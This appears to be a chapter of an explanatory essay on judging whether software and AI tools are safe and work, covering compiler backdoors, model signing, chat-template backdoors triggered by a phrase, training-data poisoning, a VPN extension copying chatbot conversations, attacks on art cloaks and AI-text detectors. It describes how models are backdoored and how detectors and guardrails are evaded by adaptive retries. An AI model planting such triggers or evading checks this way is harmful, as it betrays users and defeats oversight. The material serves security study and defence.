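Thompson's target was the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the Unix login program. The alteration is visible in the compiler's source but not in the login program's. To hide it, the attacker adds a second alteration, which inserts both alterations whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the compiler's original source. From then on, anyone who uses the altered compiler to build a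 new one from the clean source gets another altered compiler.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Reproducible builds alone don't solve this problem. If everyone uses the same altered compiler, everyone gets the same altered file, so matching files don't show that the tool is unaltered.

David A. Wheeler developed a test for this in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Say a programmer has a compiler, A, and what is supposed to be its source code, S. She wants to know whether A really corresponds to S. She finds a second compiler, T, written by different people, and does the following:

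1. She compiles S with T and gets a new compiler, B.
2. She compiles S again, this time with B, and gets another compiler, C.
3. She compares C with A, bit for bit.

B will differ from A because T and A translate source code differently. But if A is unaltered, both are translations of S, so they should do the same job and produce the same output when given S. A's makers created it by compiling S with an earlier copy of A, and she created C by compiling S with B, so C and A should be identical. If A contains Thompson's alterations, C will lack them and the two will differ.

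The test needs a compiler that gives the same output every time, and T must not contain the same trick as A. T can have other faults, even a different backdoor, as long as they do not affect this compilation. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler used an Intel compiler to check the widely used GNU C compiler and got an exact match. He also tested a small compiler with a deliberate backdoor and, as expected, it did not match.

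Wheeler's reply is good, but it answers a narrower claim than Thompson's moral. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but someone still has to read that source. Wheeler's method also replaces trust in one compiler with the assumption that the same attacker did not compromise both of two independent groups, which is much easier to believe. The attackers of 2026 did not need anything as elaborate as Thompson's attack, because a stolen token was enough.

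### Signing a model

Hashes and signatures work on weights as they do on any file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing software in April 2025. The software hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. A user can then detect a change to the weights, the settings or an accompanying script. NVIDIA started signing the models in its catalogue the same year.

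Signatures and provenance records are much less common where volunteers share models. AI companies usually publish weights at full precision, which takes up a lot of memory. Volunteers make smaller files by rounding the weights, a process called quantization, and most often save them in a format called GGUF. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 and reports that people pass these files on without signatures or provenance records.

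The original maker's signature can't verify a quantized copy, because quantization changes the file. A signature from Meta, for example, wouldn't match a stranger's quantized copy of Llama Guard. The stranger could sign the copy, but that would only show who made it. Repeating the conversion is more promising, because quantization is fairly simple arithmetic on a fixed set of numbers. A second person with the same software and settings should often get the same file.

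### Files that run code and templates that give instructions

Some model files can harm a computer before the model runs. Pickle, a Python format that developers have long used for weights, stores an object's data along with instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call other functions, so a malicious pickle file can run a program as soon as someone loads it. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, warn that a safetensors model may still be unsafe to run, because the weights themselves can contain harmful behaviour. Other files in the folder can also be malicious, even if the weights file is safe. In the fake Privacy Filter, the malware came from a loader script that visitors had to run themselves.

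A chat template is another part of a model that most users never look at. It is a short program that puts the conversation into the format the model learned in training, and it runs every time someone sends a message. A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights. Fogel and colleagues left the weights unchanged but altered the templates to add hidden instructions whenever a user's message contained a certain phrase. Across eighteen models, the phrase reduced the accuracy of factual answers from 90% to 15% on average. Without the phrase, the models performed as well as before.

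The researchers also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, whose security scans raised no warning. The scans checked for malware and unsafe file formats, and a template is ordinary text. At the time of the paper, Hugging Face had not committed to a fix.

A template is much easier to check than billions of weights. A programmer can extract it and compare it line by line with the one the original maker published, and Fogel and colleagues released software that does this. The block they added was fewer than ten lines long. But companies often change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own safety instructions, so a difference is a reason to read the template but doesn't prove an attack.

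### Why nobody can rebuild the weights

With a reproducible build, an outsider can confirm that a program came from its published source. The equivalent for a model would be to train it again from the same data and compare the weights, but this almost never works.

Outsiders often lack the training data, as with OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Training also involves chance, because the weights start as random numbers and the software shuffles the examples. A maker can record the starting point of the random number generator so that others get the same sequence, but the arithmetic causes a subtler problem.

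Computers store most of these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order in which they combine the pieces can vary between runs or between types of chip. Each difference is tiny, but training feeds the result of one step into the next, often for hundreds of thousands of steps, so the weights from two runs drift apart.

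Developers can force a fixed order, though this usually slows training somewhat. An outsider would then also need the same software versions, similar hardware, and enough money to repeat the training. Without a fixed order and a matching setup, two untampered runs produce different weights, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

Someone who slips bad examples into the training data therefore has an advantage over the people who attacked Trivy and LiteLLM. The maker unknowingly trains on the poisoned data, then hashes, signs and publishes the resulting weights. Every user who checks the weights confirms that they are exactly what the maker released.

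## Whether the tool acts against its user

Poisoned training data can make a model act against its users without its maker knowing. A maker can also add harmful behaviour on purpose, and no hash or signature will reveal it. This happened with Urban VPN Proxy, a browser extension whose "AI protection" feature warned people about sharing personal data with chatbots.

### How the extension copied conversations

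Koi, the security firm that exposed the copying, found that the extension checked which sites the user had open. When the user visited ChatGPT, Claude or one of six other chatbots, the extension inserted a script written for that site into the page. The script replaced the two standard browser functions that web pages use to exchange data with their servers. The replacements did the same job but also gave the extension a copy of all the data. The script then picked out the prompts, replies and times, and another part of the extension compressed them and sent them to two Urban VPN servers.

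The chatbot worked as usual, so the user had no reason to notice the copying. It was on by default, had no off setting, and continued when the VPN was disconnected. The warnings ran separately from the copying. If a user ignored a warning about her email address, the address went to both the chatbot's maker and Urban VPN. If she deleted it before submitting the prompt, she probably kept it from both, since the script copied what the page sent. The protection feature may have worked as advertised on the few details it flagged, while Urban VPN got the rest of the conversation.

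Koi found the same code in three more of the publisher's products: 1ClickVPN Proxy, Urban Browser Guard and Urban Ad Blocker. Each of the four products had a Chrome and an Edge version, and the eight store pages together showed about 8.03 million users. Antipov (2026), in *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном*, warns against treating this total as a count of victims, because it includes people who never opened a chatbot and counts anyone with two of the extensions twice. Nobody outside the publisher knows how many conversations it collected.

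### What the company disclosed

Urban VPN updated its privacy policy on June 25, 2025, two weeks before it released version 5.5.0. The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) quotes the new policy, in which the company said it would collect prompts and chatbot replies and could not guarantee that it would remove all sensitive information from them. The company also said it shared users' browsing data with BiScience, a data broker that, according to The Hacker News, owns Urban VPN's publisher.

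Koi could see conversations being sent to Urban VPN's servers, but not what happened to them there, so its claim that the company sold them rests largely on the policy. The policy includes the sentence "We also disclose the AI prompts for marketing analytics purposes." This supports the claim that conversations were passed on from Urban VPN, but as Antipov notes, the public record does not establish how much data third parties received or on what terms.

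The company disclosed the collection and gave users a free VPN in exchange for their data, but several facts weaken the argument that this did them no wrong. The setup screen mentioned "ChatAI communication" but presented the processing as part of the protection. People who had installed the extension before July 2025 never saw that version of the screen, and new users could not accept the VPN and refuse the copying. The Chrome store page, which people were more likely to read than the policy, declared that user data was "Not being sold to third parties, outside of the approved use cases".

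Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) calls Urban VPN's collection of AI chats "technically disclosed" but far outside what users expected. Malwarebytes sells a rival VPN and Koi sells extension monitoring, so both gain from the story, but Urban VPN's own policy confirms the collection. Disclosure affects whether the company deceived people, but it doesn't make the tool harmless to someone who installed it to keep her conversations private.

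The phrase "approved use cases" refers to exceptions in Google's rules. In January 2025 an anonymous researcher quoted by The Hacker News accused BiScience and its partners of building features that supposedly needed people's browsing history, so they could claim an exception for collecting it. A feature that checks prompts for personal data would fit this pattern, because it gives an extension a reason to read every prompt. There is no direct evidence that Urban VPN added the feature for that reason.

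### How the stores and the company responded

Seven of the eight extensions had "Featured" badges when Koi published its findings on December 15, 2025. Google removed its badges within days, and all four Chrome versions were gone from its store by December 18. Microsoft also removed its badges, and the Edge versions were gone by December 23. Koi's researcher could not tell whether Google or the publisher had removed the Chrome versions.

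Koi argues that Google's reviewers either did not examine the copying code or saw no problem with it. But Koi does not say when Google awarded the badge, so the reviewers may instead have examined an earlier version, which did not copy conversations.

Urban VPN Proxy was soon available again. The Chrome Web Store's *Urban VPN Proxy* page listed version 5.11.2, dated January 12, 2026. By the time the page listed version 5.11.8, dated February 12, it showed an average of 4.7 stars from 60,200 ratings, the same average as before the scandal. The page disclosed that some optional features send visited addresses and records of clicks to the company "for security analysis".

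In spring 2026, Tom's Guide's *Urban VPN has released its own in-house protocol* re-examined the privacy policy and found that it still covered prompts and replies, and sharing with BiScience. The company's site also had a "Do not sell" page with opt-out steps. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether newer versions still copy conversations, but the policy would allow it.

A California user sued the publisher and its parent company on December 3, 2026, in a proposed class action accusing them of wiretapping (Kim, 2026, *VPN Tool 'Featured' By Google Sold AI Chats, User Says*). Before the suit, TechRadar's *Urban VPN under legal scrutiny* (2026) reported that lawyers were assessing whether California's law against secretly recording private communications covers conversations with a chatbot. The company did not answer several news outlets, but Antipov reports that it has since rejected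 the accusation of secret collection in a statement on its site.

### What outsiders can observe

Koi could read the copying code because browser extensions arrive as JavaScript, text that the browser runs directly. Publishers can make the code hard to read, but they have to deliver it. A desktop program usually arrives as processor instructions or as scrambled code, as part of Glaze does. Outsiders can reverse-engineer such a program with enough effort, but watching what it does is often easier.

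**Permissions** are the quickest thing to check. A browser lists the sites an extension can read, and a phone or a Mac asks before an app uses the microphone. A permission limits what a tool can do, but doesn't show what it does within that limit. An honest version of Urban VPN's warning feature would also have needed to read every prompt, so a user could not have told the two apart from their permissions. Permissions are more revealing when they are unrelated to the tool's job, as when a cloak asks for the user's contacts.

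**Network traffic** is more informative. A tester can record which servers a program contacts, when, and how much data it sends. Encryption usually hides the contents, but on her own computer she can often route the traffic through a program that decrypts it. If that fails, she can paste a very long prompt into a chatbot and look for a burst of data to a server other than the chatbot's, which may be a copy of the prompt. If the tool is a VPN, she should run this test with it disconnected, because a connected VPN sends all her traffic through the company's servers, making copies hard to pick out.

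Outsiders have run experiments on whole groups of products. UC Davis' *Big Help or Big Brother?* describes tests of AI assistants that run as browser extensions. The assistants often collected personal information and shared it with their makers' servers and with third-party trackers, which record people's activity across sites.

Changes to files also leave traces. That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* used a Mac's log of file changes to reconstruct an installation that took 14 minutes and 28 seconds while nobody touched the browser. However, such a log won't catch a program that steals data by reading files without changing them. Recording every read requires other software and produces a great deal of data to go through.

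An artist can test Glaze by disconnecting her computer from the internet, but this test is less conclusive because a program can save data while offline and send it after she reconnects.

### The GPL code in Glaze

People can also learn what a closed program is made of. On March 18, 2023, NoxAeternum (2023) started a discussion of Glaze, then a new program, on the forum MetaFilter, under the title *Defeating AI With A Coat Of Glaze*. A commenter there quoted the notice for Glaze's second beta, released the same day. According to the notice, the makers had rewritten the front end, the part of the program the user sees, "from scratch", and the new version had "no reliance on GPL code".

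The GPL, or General Public License, is a free software licence. Anyone can use and change code under it, but anyone who distributes a program containing that code has to offer the program's source on the same terms. That was a problem for Glaze, whose makers want to keep its source private. The notice implies that the first beta depended on GPL code, so the public learned something about what was in a program whose source they could not read.

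The quoted notice does not credit anyone with finding the code. An outsider could have found it without the source, because borrowed code often leaves recognisable traces, such as error messages, file names or the layout of a window. The search is fairly easy because the investigator can compare the tool with the public original.

Harmful code is much harder to find than borrowed code, because there is no public copy to compare it with. Finding borrowed code also doesn't show that a program mistreats its users. The GPL problem concerned other programmers' rights, and an artist who used the first beta had no reason to think the program had stolen her pictures.

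### How far a clean result reaches

A tester who catches a tool copying private data has shown that it is not harmless. If she finds nothing, her result applies only to the version she tested, for the time she watched it, under the conditions she set up.

A careful test of Urban VPN Proxy in June 2025 would have correctly found that it did not copy conversations. A few weeks later, that result would no longer have applied to anyone whose browser had installed version 5.5.0, which did copy them. A user could turn off automatic updates until someone has tested the new version, but it is possible that no one will.

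The length of a test matters because a program can collect data and send it later. Mishcon de Reya's *malicious chrome extensions harvest ai conversations from 900k users* describes extensions that worked as users expected but sent out the users' conversations about every 30 minutes. A tester who watches such an extension for 10 minutes, starting at a random moment, has a one in three chance of seeing it send anything. If a program sends data once a week, an hour's test has a 1 in 168 chance of catching it. A program could also wait for a fixed period after starting up, so that a short test straight after installation would always miss it.

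The test conditions can matter even more. Urban VPN's scripts ran only on the sites of eight chatbots, so a tester who spent a day reading newspaper sites would have missed them. A program could also behave differently in another country, after a certain date, or on a computer that looks like a laboratory machine. Its publisher might also turn on the behaviour from a server after the test, without releasing a new version.

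Koi avoided some of these problems by reading the code. Someone who does this can find a script for Claude without visiting Claude, and can date a change by comparing versions. Koi compared versions and found no copying of AI conversations before version 5.5.0. But, as with the fake Privacy Filter, reading the code doesn't reveal instructions that the program will fetch later, and Koi's findings don't cover versions released after its report. A formal audit may have access to more of the code, but it also examines a particular version.

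### Limiting what the tool can reach

A user who cannot establish that a tool is harmless can still limit the harm it could do. Security engineers follow a rule called least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. She can run the tool offline, refuse permissions it doesn't need and give it copies instead of originals. She can also use a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the program can reach only the files and connections she allows. She can do all this without understanding the program, but how much it helps depends on what access the tool needs to work.

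Containment suits the desktop version of Glaze well because the program needs a picture and returns an altered one. An illustrator can put copies of her pictures in an empty folder and run Glaze in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside her own) that can reach only that folder and has no network. This may be slower if the virtual machine can't use her graphics card. Glaze was already slow on some computers when it was new. One artist in the MetaFilter discussion reported about 20 minutes per image on a laptop, but disconnecting for that long is only a small inconvenience.

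She should delete the virtual machine before anything in it can go online, in case the program has saved data to send later. She still has to take the cloaked pictures out of it, and they contain small changes that she can't interpret. A hostile program could hide information in those changes, and she would publish it when she posted the pictures. But because the program ran inside the virtual machine, it had no access to her passwords or her other files, so the worst secret it could hide is probably how to undo the cloak.

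A chat extension is much harder to contain because it has to read the conversation while the browser is online. Browsers let users limit which sites an extension can read, but they normally have no setting that lets it read a page and stops it from sending data out. Blocking the two servers that Koi identified would have stopped the copying for a while, but the publisher could have used the next update to send the data to new addresses.

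The user could keep a separate browser for chatbots, with no extensions installed. That would stop an extension like Urban VPN's from reading the conversations, but she would also lose its warnings. If she wants help masking personal data, OpenAI's Privacy Filter is easier to contain because it can process a prompt on a disconnected computer before she pastes it into the chatbot.

With a hosted detector such as Pangram, the user has no program to put in a sandbox. She has to send her text to the company's server and rely on the company's promises about how it will be handled. She can only limit what she sends, for example by removing names or submitting a few pages instead of a whole manuscript, but a detector may judge an excerpt or an edited copy differently from the complete text.

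Containment works against theft because a program can't steal data it can't reach, but it doesn't make the tool's output more accurate. A malware scanner in a perfect sandbox can still label a dangerous file benign, and two detectors that give conflicting results for an article would still do so on a disconnected computer. A teacher who removes a student's name before submitting an essay to a detector protects the student's privacy, but she may still falsely accuse the student of cheating if the detector wrongly labels the essay as AI-written.

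## Whether the tool works

A teacher who accuses a student of using AI because a detector flagged the essay will probably never find out whether the detector was right. A student who wrote the essay herself will deny using AI, but so will most who did use it. The teacher learns even less about the AI-written essays that the detector missed, because she grades them like the rest.

An artist who uses a cloak such as Glaze also has trouble telling whether it works. A mimic trains a model on his own computer and has no reason to tell her the results. If she finds imitations of her work online, that doesn't show the cloak failed, because the mimic may have used pictures she posted before she had heard of Glaze. If she finds none, the cloak may have worked, or nobody may have tried to copy her.

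### Why bad tools can stay on the market

Economists call such a product a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, where one of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so he has to take the surgeon's word that he needed the operation.

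George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how a market can collapse when buyers can't judge quality. His main example was used cars, but the argument also applies to detectors. Suppose half the detectors on sale are good and worth $100 a year to a school, and the other half are worthless. A school that can't tell them apart will pay at most $50. If a good detector costs its maker $60 a year to run, the maker loses money at that price and stops selling it. Once schools realise that only worthless detectors remain, they won't pay anything. The market collapses, even though a school would have paid $70 for a detector it knew was good, and the maker would have sold it at that price.

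Akerlof also described ways around the problem, such as guarantees and brand names. A guarantee does little for the buyer of a credence good, because if she can't tell that the product failed, she doesn't know when to ask for her money back. A brand name helps only if somebody finds out about the failures, since otherwise a bad maker's reputation never suffers.

The argument fits Glaze less well because Glaze is free, so its makers gain no revenue by overstating what it does. But using it still takes processing time and slightly changes artists' pictures, and artists can't see whether it protects their work. Researchers can check by trying to mimic an artist's style from the protected pictures.

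### Tests of Glaze

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two other cloaks, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, the study behind the attack of June 2024. They cloaked 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They then trained an image generator on the cloaked pictures and had it produce images for ten prompts, such as "an astronaut riding a horse".

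Five paid online workers then compared each image with one from a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected work. In one study they chose the image that looked better, and in another the image closer to the artist's style. If they chose the image from the generator trained on cloaked art 50% of the time, the cloak had made no difference. A strong cloak would bring that figure close to 0%.

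Hönig and colleagues tried four ways of getting around the cloaks, all of which a person without much skill could apply. The best had a median score above 40% against each cloak. When they trained a generator on pictures cloaked with Glaze without trying to get around the cloak, the workers still preferred the resulting images 30% of the time.

That second result is more worrying for artists, because the figures in Glaze's own evaluation implied a score of at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues got that limit by adding the 4% of unprotected art for which imitation failed to the 6% of cloaked art for which it succeeded. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked people different questions, with the original asking whether each imitation had succeeded. Hönig and colleagues think the gap comes mostly from the training software. They used a standard script from Hugging Face, while Glaze's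 makers used another with different settings. Neither script was meant to defeat Glaze, and an artist cannot control which one a mimic will use.

The paper's claim that mimics can "easily" bypass all these protections slightly overstates its results. At a score of 40%, the workers still slightly preferred images from unprotected art. The researchers got scores at or above 50% by comparing the best of four attempts on cloaked art with a single attempt on unprotected art. A real mimic can also make four attempts, but the comparison then measures persistence as well as the weakness of the cloak.

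The raters were also not artists. Hönig and colleagues tried to recruit artists, but most were reluctant to join a study that might expose the tools' limits. The researchers argue that ordinary people's judgment still matters because they are artists' potential customers. This is reasonable if the artist mainly fears losing commissions.

Protection varied widely between artists. The attacks were least successful on artists whose style the generator imitated badly even from unprotected pictures. Such an artist might see a poor imitation of her work and credit the cloak, even though the generator would have failed without it. Hönig and colleagues point out that the tools gave artists no way to check how vulnerable they were.

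An artist with a suitable graphics card could try a small version of the experiment at home, but it is easy to get wrong. When Glaze was new, Spawning reported in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it had got around the tool in less than an hour. Spawning, a company, had its own scheme for opting pictures out of AI training, so it had an interest in the result. It used eight works by Salvador Dalí and judged the output by eye. Its staff thought the images generated from cloaked pictures looked like Dalí's work even before they had tried to remove the cloaking. The University of Chicago team warns that Glaze does little for styles the image generator has already learned, such as Van Gogh's, and Dalí's is probably another. The test is therefore weak evidence about how well Glaze protects an illustrator whose work was not in the generator's training data. She would need to train one generator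 on her cloaked pictures and another on the originals, and compare the results.

### How Glaze's makers replied

An attack called IMPRESS preceded the June 2024 attack. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the original IMPRESS code and responded in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. They objected, among other things, that the attack had a limited effect for artists who were not already famous historical figures. Hönig and colleagues included living artists partly for this reason, and their best method scored 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones. The objection therefore did not hold for the June 2024 attack, though it may have been right about IMPRESS.

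In their reply to Hönig and colleagues, the University of Chicago team conceded more, confirming that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. They also argued that the attack often damages the picture, especially faces and textured art, so a mimic who removes more of the cloak also loses more of the style he wants to copy. But they based this argument partly on their own reconstruction of the attack. After Hönig and colleagues shared the real code, the team added to their reply that it produced better images than their reconstruction had.

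They posted sample pictures as evidence for the improved version 2.1. This is much weaker evidence than a study with raters who don't know which picture is which. Version 2.1 may well resist this attack better, but nobody can tell from a few samples how much better.

The two groups also disagree about whether an imperfect cloak is worth having. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who feel protected will post work they would otherwise have kept offline. Glaze's makers reply that spam filters and antivirus programs are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them, and that artists know they will have to update their tools and cloak their pictures again.

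People see the spam that gets through a filter, so they know roughly how well it works and can replace it. The comparison between spam filters and Glaze leaves out that an artist doesn't see the imitations, and can't add a new cloak to a copy that a mimic has already saved. If she would have posted the picture without Glaze, she has lost some time and a little image quality, and may have gained some protection. If the cloak persuaded her to post it, she may have made a serious mistake. Neither side offers figures on how many artists are in each position.

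### LightShed and Nightshade

Hönig and colleagues did not test Nightshade, but Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) tested it in *LightShed*, along with Glaze and other cloaks. Their program identifies altered pictures and then tries to remove the alteration. In their tests, it recognised 99.98% of the Nightshade pictures and did not flag any unaltered ones.

These figures measure recognition. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, reported the 99.98% in the same sentence as the claim that LightShed "effectively removed" the protection, so a quick reader could easily think the number measures removal too.

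Recognising Nightshade pictures is enough to let a company discard them before training a model. That would satisfy an artist who only wants companies to leave her work alone. But Nightshade is meant to damage the models of companies that take pictures without permission, and it can't do this if they discard the altered pictures first.

The evidence on removing cloaks is mixed. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, tried LightShed on cat pictures cloaked with Mist. They trained a generator to produce more cats and asked 15 people to compare the results. In more than 85% of pairs, people preferred the cat from uncloaked pictures to the cat from pictures that LightShed had cleaned. A general-purpose image model did far better. In more than 80% of pairs, people found the cats from pictures it had cleaned more convincing than those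 from pictures that had never been cloaked.

However, Pleimling and colleagues also found no statistically significant preference for cats from uncloaked pictures over cats from pictures with Mist still on them, so it is unclear how much Mist protected the pictures before anyone tried to remove it. The study was small and did not test Glaze or Nightshade, but it does count against the idea that LightShed works on every cloak. The result is hard to attribute to rivalry, because one of the researchers, Murtuza Jadliwala, also worked on LightShed.

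An artist who relies on the makers to tell her about attacks may not learn about LightShed. The University of Chicago's Glaze page lists two known attacks, IMPRESS and the attack of June 2024, though it does say plainly that Glaze is "not a permanent solution". LightShed's code is available only to researchers who ask for it, which makes it harder for mimics to use but also harder for artists to test.

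### The detector that claimed 98%

Detectors are easier to test than cloaks, because testers can use text whose origin they know. Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of making a false, misleading or unsupported claim. The FTC's complaint cited independent tests in which the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, which an FTC official described as no better than a coin toss.

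In its complaint, the FTC blames a mismatch between the detector and the text customers gave it. Workado had said that it built the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleges that the model was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's users were submitting marketing text. The detector might have worked better for a university, though the FTC does not say how it performed on essays.

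The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes the 53% slightly differently, as the share of "non-academic AI-generated text" that the model classified correctly. On that reading, the figure shows how much AI text the detector caught but not how often it mistook human writing for AI. A detector that catches 53% of AI text and almost never flags human writing is much better than a coin toss. The figure is far below 98% on either reading, but anyone deciding whether to believe one of the detector's flags needs to know which reading is right.

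Workado settled, so no court examined the evidence. The order became final on August 28, 2025, according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, a note from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The FTC now requires Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence" before it makes any claim about how well its detectors work, to keep that evidence, and to email customers about the case. The proposed order also required Workado to publish a description of the evidence within a day of making a claim, which would give buyers something to check. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

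The order binds only one company and does not settle how much testing is enough. Another law firm's note, Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), says the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing. Still, the case is a good example of a regulator doing what buyers could not. The FTC official also complained that misleading claims make it harder for honest companies to reach customers, which is essentially Akerlof's argument.

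### Independent tests of other detectors

Some detectors do well when outsiders test them. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, with an open-source one, on texts of many lengths and genres. Pangram's rates of false alarms and missed AI text were both near zero. It was the only detector that could keep false alarms to 0.5% or less without missing much more AI text. It also stayed accurate on texts that "humanizer" programs had rewritten to look less like AI output.

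This result fits with Pangram 4's low rate of false alarms on older web pages. It also suggests that Pangram is more likely than GPTZero to be right when they disagree about a newspaper article, though it doesn't prove who wrote the article. Pangram has changed since the 2025 comparison, so the result may not hold for the current version.

Deepfake detectors have a weaker record. Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected videos, audio recordings and images that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fakes from real material, open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video than they had on earlier test sets, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than human forensic analysts. Generators and detectors have changed since 2024, so these numbers are a poor guide to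 any current product. But the size of the drop is a good reason to distrust an accuracy figure that a company measured on fakes made in a laboratory.

### How often a flag is right

Even a detector with low error rates can produce many false accusations. Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by AI, and the detector catches 90% of those, or 45. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 950 human essays, or 9 or 10, about 83% of its flags are right.

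If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the detector flags 47 or 48 human essays as well as the 45 by AI. Only about 49% of the flags are then right, so a teacher who acts on every one will accuse more innocent students than guilty ones. The company could still truthfully advertise that its detector catches 90% of AI essays and clears 95% of human ones.

In general, if *p* is the share of essays written by AI, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are right is:

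*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *p*, which is a property of the students, not the detector. The table shows the share of flags that are correct for a detector that catches 90% of AI essays.

| AI-written essays per 1,000 | With 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 15% |
| 50 | 83% | 49% |
| 200 | 96% | 82% |

A teacher whose students rarely cheat should therefore trust a flag less than a teacher who uses the same detector but whose students often cheat. If the detector gives an essay a score of 95%, that may not mean there is a 95% chance AI wrote it, because the detector has no data on how common AI essays are in her class.

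The formula also shows why the two readings of Workado's 53% matter. If a detector catches 53% of the 50 AI essays among the same 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the human essays, about 74% of its flags are right. If it instead wrongly flags 47% of the human essays, roughly as a coin toss would, under 6% of its flags are right.

### How much a clean test is worth

A teacher can measure the false-alarm rate herself by running the detector on essays that no AI could have written, such as ones students handed in before ChatGPT existed. If it flags none of 100 such essays, the false-alarm rate could still be above zero, since she may have been lucky.

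Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* random tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If the detector wrongly flags a share *f* of human essays, the chance that it flags none of *n* essays is (1 − *f*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so a clean result would be very unlikely at any higher rate.

For the teacher, 100 clean essays mean a false-alarm rate below about 3%. At 3%, the detector would still flag 28 or 29 of the 950 human essays in the example. She would need 300 clean essays to show that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

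A similar calculation works for a few failures. With two, the limit is about 6.3/*n*. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages, so its limit is about 0.03%, even if both pages really were human. At that rate, the detector would probably flag none of the 950 human essays.

Both calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of the cases in which people will use the tool, but the web pages were not student essays. A detector might do worse on essays by students writing in a second language, for example, and a large test on web pages would not reveal it. Workado's detector illustrates the risk, if the FTC is right that it was trained on one kind of writing while its customers submitted another. The teacher's old essays are more representative because they come from the same school and much the same assignments, but students' writing changes and the company may update the detector after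 her test.

A random test is also very unlikely to reveal a failure that only one rare phrase triggers, and it can mislead if the product behaves differently during testing.

### Opponents who adapt

The rule of three does not hold when an opponent chooses the cases. Suppose a detector misses only 1% of AI-written essays. A student with access to the same detector could generate many versions of his essay, check each one, and hand in the first that passes. If each version has an independent 1% chance of passing, he has about a 95% chance of finding one within 300 tries, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. The detector would then miss nearly every essay submitted this way, even though it still misses only 1% of random AI essays.

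Testers call an evaluation static if they fix the test cases in advance, and adaptive if they know the defence and look for ways around it. Jabarian and Imas' test with humanizers was closer to real use than a test on plain AI text, but it was still static, because the humanizers did not keep rewriting the text until Pangram no longer detected it. The same problem applies to guardrails and AI malware scanners, since an attacker can keep changing a request or a program until one version gets through.

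An artist has to choose her cloak before she posts a picture, but a mimic can save the picture and wait for a better attack. Hönig and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should test cloaks adaptively, as they do other defences against attacks on AI models. They add that this is hard to do well, because researchers have repeatedly broken published defences whose adaptive tests were too weak.

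A mimic may not need to design an attack. Pleimling and colleagues removed protections using general image models that they had not adapted to any particular cloak, and larger and more advanced models did this better. A cloak that resists every model available today could fail against one that a company releases next year for an unrelated purpose.

They also tried rebuilding two defences to withstand their own attack. One protects photographs of faces from manipulation, and only 17% of the rebuilt images survived. The other marks pictures so their owner can tell if someone has trained a model on them, and the attack still cut its detection rate from 99% to zero. These were fairly quick attempts by people who had not designed the original defences, and the first used only 17 pictures, so a dedicated team might do better. But the results make it harder to believe that Glaze's makers can permanently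 fix each weakness after someone points it out.

A teacher can know much more about how often an AI detector will lead her to accuse an innocent student than about how many guilty ones she will miss. Students who write their own essays aren't trying to trigger the detector, so a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary human essays should hold up fairly well if her students' essays and her version of the detector are similar to those tested. The share of AI essays the detector catches is much less dependable, because students who use AI have a reason to evade it. An artist who uses a cloak faces only this second kind of uncertainty, since everyone the cloak is meant to stop has a reason to get around it.

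## Whether a hidden backdoor can be found by testing or reading the model

The maker of an AI-text detector could train its model to label any essay "human" if the spaces between the words spell out a secret code. It could then sell codes to students, who might otherwise have to rewrite their AI-written essays many times to get past the detector. A teacher who tested the detector on old essays would notice nothing, because none of them would contain a code.

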